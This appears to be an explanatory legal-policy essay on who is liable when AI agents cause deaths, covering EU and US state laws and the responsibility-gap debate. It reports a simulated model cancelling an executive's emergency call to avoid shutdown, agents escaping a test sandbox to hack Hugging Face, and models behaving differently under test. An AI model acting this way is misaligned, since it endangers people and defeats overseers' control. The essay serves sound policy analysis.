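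Advice is harder to regulate because it leaves the president free to choose. If a model drew up the list of options and, like the models in Payne's game, never proposed a concession, the president could pick anything on the list but would see no way to back down. A warning of incoming missiles would also leave only minutes to decide, and GPT-5.2, the most restrained player in games without a deadline, escalated much further in games with one. Banning AI from such work altogether might be a mistake, since software could also spot a false alarm that tired officers missed. A more useful rule would require advisers to tell the president which warnings and options came from AI, and to confirm any warning with a sensor that doesn't depend on the same software.

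### From a simulated death to a real one

A test measures how often a model acts harmfully in a situation researchers have set up. The number of deaths in real use also depends on how often that situation arises and how often something else prevents the harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model cancels the alert in 60% of tests and monitors a million real alerts a year. If one alert in ten million involves a trapped person who is about to shut the model down, then with no other safeguard the model would deliberately leave someone to die about once every 17 years. If it also mistook a genuine emergency for a false alarm once in every 100,000 alerts, it would cancel ten genuine calls a year. A company that tested its alarm software only for deliberate harm could therefore miss the greater danger.

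This calculation assumes that contrived situations arise by chance, but someone could create one on purpose. If the model reads the company's email, an outsider who wanted the executive dead could send messages that reproduce the conditions of Anthropic's test, so the rarity of those conditions offers little protection. Limits on what the software can do, such as giving it no way to cancel an emergency call, are more dependable than a low score because they hold whatever messages the model receives.

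Even if a model passes the alert test 100 times in a row, its true failure rate in that test could still be as high as about 3%. Its failure rate in real use could be much higher if it behaved differently because it detected signs of a test.

A single simulation in which a model chooses a lethal act is enough to show that its training has not ruled out such acts. It can't show that a deployed agent will kill anyone. But if a company has seen its model cancel a dying man's emergency call in a simulation, and then gives that model control of real alarms, it will struggle to persuade a court that nobody could have foreseen a resulting death.

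## Laws and liability rules that apply across sectors

General AI laws mostly give companies duties to meet before anyone dies, and regulators can fine companies that fail to meet them. Liability law determines who has to pay after a death. Both may apply to the same death, but only liability law is likely to compensate the family.

An invented case shows how the rules differ. A private ambulance company uses an AI agent to rank emergency calls. A software firm built the agent on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) made by a third company. The agent puts a man with chest pain at the bottom of the queue, and he dies waiting. Doctors agree that a prompt ambulance would have saved him. A supervisor could have moved his call up, but was watching 60 calls an hour. The software firm knew from its tests that the agent sometimes ranked callers too low if they sounded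 calm.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is probably the broadest AI statute, but it excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act would not cover Lavender or the Molniya drone even if a European army used them. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so a police force that used the same software to find a suspect would have to comply.

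The Act's main duties cover "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks emergency calls. AI that is a safety component of a medical device also qualifies if the device needs an outside safety assessment. Cars come under separate EU vehicle rules, although the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it adds to those rules.

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data, test its accuracy and build in automatic logging. The company that uses the system must keep the logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. In the ambulance case, the logs might show whether the agent had underrated other calm callers before the man died.

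These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as the ambulance agent, and on 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies. The delay also matters for systems put on the market before the new dates, because the Act generally covers them only if their makers later change the design significantly.

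Under the Act, the maker of a high-risk system must report a death to the national authority as soon as it establishes or suspects that the system caused it, and no later than ten days after learning of the death. Until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation. That is a useful rule for software, since a company could otherwise update the agent overnight and leave nobody able to reproduce the mistake. (Makers of medical devices report deaths under the separate rules for devices.)

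Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to assess severe risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. Breaches of the main high-risk duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The dead man's family would receive none of this money, because the Act doesn't create a right to compensation.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

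Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act requires a human to confirm each result only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. So the ambulance company could lawfully let the agent rank every call while a supervisor watched.

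In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what they require. People defer to bad advice from algorithms, override good advice and rarely notice which is which. The policies can then do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier to adopt software nobody should use, and shifts the blame from the officials who bought it to the employee who failed to catch its mistake.

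The company in the ambulance case had created a job that nobody could do well, because the supervisor had at most one minute per call. An inquiry could still find, perhaps correctly, that the supervisor had failed to correct an obvious error, and the company might truthfully say that it had complied with a rule on oversight.

Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public could review the justification and evidence before the agency adopted the software.

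Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name, which suggests that European lawmakers understood the problem. The Act also requires overseers to have the competence, training and authority for the job. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that they must catch, so a company could train its overseers well and still have them miss most errors.

A better reply is that oversight works for some tasks. A supervisor with ten calls an hour and a screen that highlights chest pain would probably have caught this mistake. Human review may also be worth having even if it doesn't improve accuracy, because a caller can argue with a person. Green's criticism is therefore much stronger against laws that rely on a human check than against human checks in general. A regulator could test whether a company's supervisors catch errors by requiring drills. If the company planted 100 wrongly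 ranked calls and its supervisors corrected only 15 (invented figures), the company could hardly present their review as a safeguard.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. Under product liability, a maker must pay for harm caused by a defective product. This liability is strict, so the injured person doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) predicts that the directive will make it easier to get compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

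The previous directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software was a product. The new one covers software whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, except free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. The family in the ambulance case could claim against the software firm, and also against the model's developer if the model was a defective component. They could not use the directive against the ambulance company, which only used the product.

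Makers could previously escape liability by showing that a defect had probably not existed when they sold the product. That defence would help makers of software that changes after sale, so the directive restricts it. A maker stays liable for defects that come from updates, or from a failure to supply necessary safety updates, as long as the software is within the maker's control. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. Under the directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

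A maker can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. Member states may abolish this defence. Where it remains available, a company might use it if the behaviour surprised the whole field, but not if only that company had failed to look for it. The software firm in the example could not use it, because its own tests had found the problem.

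The family must prove that the product was defective, that the man died and that the defect caused his death. This could be ruinously expensive with software, so the directive makes proof easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, but the company can try to disprove it.

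The hardest question would probably be what counts as a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and people can't expect every call to be ranked correctly, since human dispatchers make mistakes too. One wrong ranking might not be enough to show a defect. A pattern of underrating calm callers would be much better evidence, but the software firm holds the records needed to find one.

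In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims against companies that use AI. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's carelessness had caused what its AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A claim against the ambulance company therefore depends on the national law of each member state.

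### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" comes closer than any other American statute to describing an autonomous lethal decision. The definition covers a model that, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", carries out a cyberattack or does something that "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human had done it. It also covers models that help make weapons of mass destruction or evade their developer's control. In each case, there must be a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

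The statute compares the model with a human offender, so nobody has to establish that the model has a mind. But murder usually requires a particular state of mind, and the statute doesn't explain how to find one in a model. Its list of crimes also leaves out manslaughter and negligent homicide. If an agent misranked calls during a disaster and 60 people died, the deaths might not count as a catastrophic risk, because the same mistake by a human dispatcher would not be murder.

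Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting threshold is much lower than 50 deaths, since losing control of a model counts if it injures or kills even one person. The ambulance death would probably not count, because the agent was doing its assigned job badly and nobody had lost control of it.

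New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the normal reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The legislature originally set the threshold for catastrophic harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments brought the law's definition closer to California's.

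Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect the same day, is similar but will also require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, as Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits are the most valuable difference between the three laws. A reporting deadline only helps if the company notices an incident and admits to it, whereas an auditor can look for incidents the company missed.

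### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it says, OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. OpenAI had told investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson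 replied that the suit singled the company out over a challenge that every major lab had identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The company also said it had since strengthened its safeguards.

OpenAI's reply may not help it much in court. If every major lab had identified the problem, the company would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

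California Attorney General Rob Bonta said at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). California had already put much of this idea into law. Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault.

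California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but this changes less than it seems to. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316*, an analysis of the bill, found no example of a defendant who had used this defence successfully. Air Canada tried a similar defence after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay. The statute prevents the defence from succeeding in future, but a family suing over a death must still prove the rest of its case.

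Bonta's suit might not settle whether an agent's acts legally count as its developer's. Most of the complaint's opening allegations concern people at OpenAI, who allegedly removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that agents had escaped and gave the public misleading assurances. A judge could find all this unlawful without attributing any of the agents' acts to the company.

In September, the legal advocacy group LASST sued OpenAI. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, LASST argues that OpenAI is responsible for its agents' conduct and that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. LASST also alleges that employees or officers caused the intrusion with actual knowledge or wilful blindness, so a court could rule on the humans' state of mind without ruling on the agents'.

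California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for the company, though the court may count differently. California also wants orders that would matter far more, requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

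A criminal case would be harder to win. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether a company could be liable under the main federal computer crime law when an autonomous agent did the hacking. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil says that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that for now the law treats an agent very differently. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told the same reporter that prosecutors would need to show at least recklessness. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, sees a possible gap in British law too, because Parliament passed the relevant act in 1990, before such agents existed.

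Calo also expects the next case to be easier to bring, because once one such incident has happened, it "shouldn't be so hard" to prove that another was foreseeable. The same reasoning would apply to deaths, since after the first inquest into a death that followed a misranked emergency call, every company selling software that ranks these calls would know about the danger.

### The responsibility gap

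Philosophers were debating this problem well before AI agents existed. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the premise that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can understand and control it well enough. A machine that learns can develop behaviour that its makers didn't write and its users can't predict. Matthias thought it would then be unjust to hold either group responsible, so society must stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

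Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. Sparrow considers an autonomous weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. The programmers can't control what the weapon has learned, and may have warned that it could attack the wrong targets. The commander didn't choose the target. The machine can't properly be punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow holds that fighting a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical.

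Sparrow's argument is least convincing about the commander. An officer who launches a weapon without being able to predict its targets takes a reckless risk with other people's lives. People often blame someone for taking such a risk, even if that person could not have known exactly who would get hurt. The argument is more convincing when the officer had good evidence that the weapon was reliable and it then failed in a way nobody had imagined.

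In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare weapons with other engineered products, for which a society decides how much risk is tolerable. If engineers build a bridge to a reasonable standard and a freak storm destroys it, there may be nobody to blame, but that doesn't make building bridges wrong. On this view, a death that is nobody's fault can be a misfortune rather than an injustice. The comparison is fair as long as the people at risk have some say in what is tolerable. Drivers and pedestrians vote for the governments that set bridge standards, but civilians at risk from a drone usually have no vote in the country that launched it.

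Some lawyers think the liability gap is largely imaginary. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) criticises "technological exceptionalism", the assumption that existing rules can't handle AI because it is opaque and unpredictable. Human decisions are also imperfect and hard to explain, yet courts deal with their results every day.

The law firm Jones Walker summarises an argument by Gervais and Nay that courts could treat an AI's intent functionally, since they already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post, goes further and proposes treating an AI's actions, and any intent behind them, as those of the company deploying it. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue instead that AI agents lack intentions, so the law should hold the people and companies behind the agents to objective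 standards, such as reasonable care.

These approaches would give different results for the model that cancelled a trapped executive's emergency call in Anthropic's simulation. If the executive had really died, a court looking for functional intent might treat the death as a deliberate killing, because the model had reasoned its way to causing it. Under an objective standard, the court would consider only whether a careful company would have let the model cancel the call. The objective standard seems better suited to most cases because it relies on evidence a court can check, whereas a model's written reasoning may not be the real cause of what it did.

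Much of the disagreement also comes from treating blame and compensation as one problem. Under a strict liability rule, a family can receive money even if nobody deserves blame. But an insurer's payment may not satisfy people who want someone to admit wrongdoing, and sending a safety driver to prison wouldn't compensate the family.

### Who would pay for the ambulance death

The table applies the main remedies to the ambulance case.

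| Rule | Who pays | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whichever of the three companies was careless | A lack of reasonable care that caused a foreseeable death |
| EU product liability | The software firm, and the developer if its model was defective | A defect that caused the death, with help from presumptions |
| Strict liability for using AI agents | The company that the law names | That the agent's ranking caused the death |
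| Compulsory insurance with no-fault cover | The insurer | That the agent's ranking caused the death |
| Corporate manslaughter (UK) | The convicted company, as a fine to the state | A gross breach of duty in which senior managers played a substantial part |
| Duties on the agent itself | The company that answers for the agent | That the agent did something unlawful for a human dispatcher |

Negligence works well here because the software firm knew from the tests that its agent underrated calm callers and sold it anyway. The ambulance company also gave one supervisor far too many calls. The developer of the model has the best defence, since it may not have known how its customers would use it. A jury could divide the fault among the three, as the jury in *Benavides* did between Tesla and the driver.

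Without those tests, the family would have to show what a reasonable company would have tested for, and Axios notes that norms for AI safety are still emerging. This gives companies an incentive to test less, because fewer tests leave fewer records that can be used against them. Courts can reduce the problem by treating the lack of testing as careless in itself. They can also infer fault from the circumstances. Anat Lior, a law professor, told Axios that a court may do this without examining the software if an autonomous car runs a red light. Ranking chest pain last is arguably similar.

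Strict liability would spare the family these arguments. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes extending the American rule for ultrahazardous activities, such as blasting with explosives, to advanced AI. Under that rule, whoever does the activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. The rule also gives a company a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of yet. Calo doubts that American courts will apply it to AI if they consider AI socially useful.

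Strict liability for AI alone could also discourage AI that saves lives. Suppose that, out of 100,000 urgent calls, an AI agent's mistakes lead to two deaths and human dispatchers' mistakes lead to five, only one of which a court would attribute to carelessness (all invented figures). The company using the agent would pay for two deaths, while its competitor with human dispatchers would pay for only one, even though the agent is safer. A legislature could avoid this by applying strict liability to both AI and human mistakes, or by keeping it for uses where AI adds a new danger, such as agents that can attack other people's computers.

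Compulsory insurance would cover damages that a company can't pay. A small software firm might go bankrupt after one large award, leaving the victim's family with nothing. Under the British rule for self-driving cars, the insurer pays first and recovers the money later. Insurers could also charge more for agents with poor safety records, though they would need good data on incidents to set the price. Compulsory insurance is less practical for the catastrophes in SB 53, because damages could exceed what any insurer would cover. Governments have dealt with the same problem in nuclear power by requiring operators to carry insurance and by limiting or sharing the liability above the insured amount.

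Criminal law can express blame when a payment seems inadequate. Under the UK's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, a company is guilty if the way it organises its activities causes a death through a gross breach of its duty of care, and senior managers played a substantial part in that breach. Prosecutors don't have to find one guilty employee, so the Act suits deaths that result from several decisions, such as releasing an AI agent despite poor test results and then understaffing the control room. American prosecutors usually have to show that some employee committed the crime before they can attribute it to the company, which makes it much harder to prosecute a company in a case like Uber's in Tempe. The British Act doesn't cover combat operations, so it would not apply to a death caused by a military drone in combat.

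The newest idea is to give legal duties to the agents themselves. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse to break important laws, and that the law could impose duties on agents without granting them rights. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which an agent would have to check its constraints, disclose what it doesn't know and keep a log that investigators can use. Such duties can't replace a company's liability, because an agent has no money and prison can't deter it, but they give courts a standard for judging the agent's conduct.

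A court could then treat the agent much as it treats an employee. If a human dispatcher had carelessly ranked the dying man's call last, the ambulance company would have had to pay, even if its managers had done nothing wrong. Ayres and Balkin argue that people should not be able to reduce their duty of care by using an AI in place of a human. Under this principle, the family would be in the same position whether a human or an AI had taken the call. It would also avoid penalising the safer company in the earlier example, since both companies would pay only for mistakes that fell below a reasonable standard.

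Employers generally aren't liable for an employee who abandons the job to pursue purposes of their own. AI companies would certainly try to use the same defence, and a developer could argue that an agent which broke out of a test had abandoned its job too. *Acting with AI* would use the log of the interaction to find where an agent departed from its authorised task, and includes strict product liability among the rules for agents that do so. That combination makes sense because an agent's tendency to leave its task comes from the way a company built, trained or deployed it, whereas an employee who robs a bank has made a personal choice that the employer didn't design.
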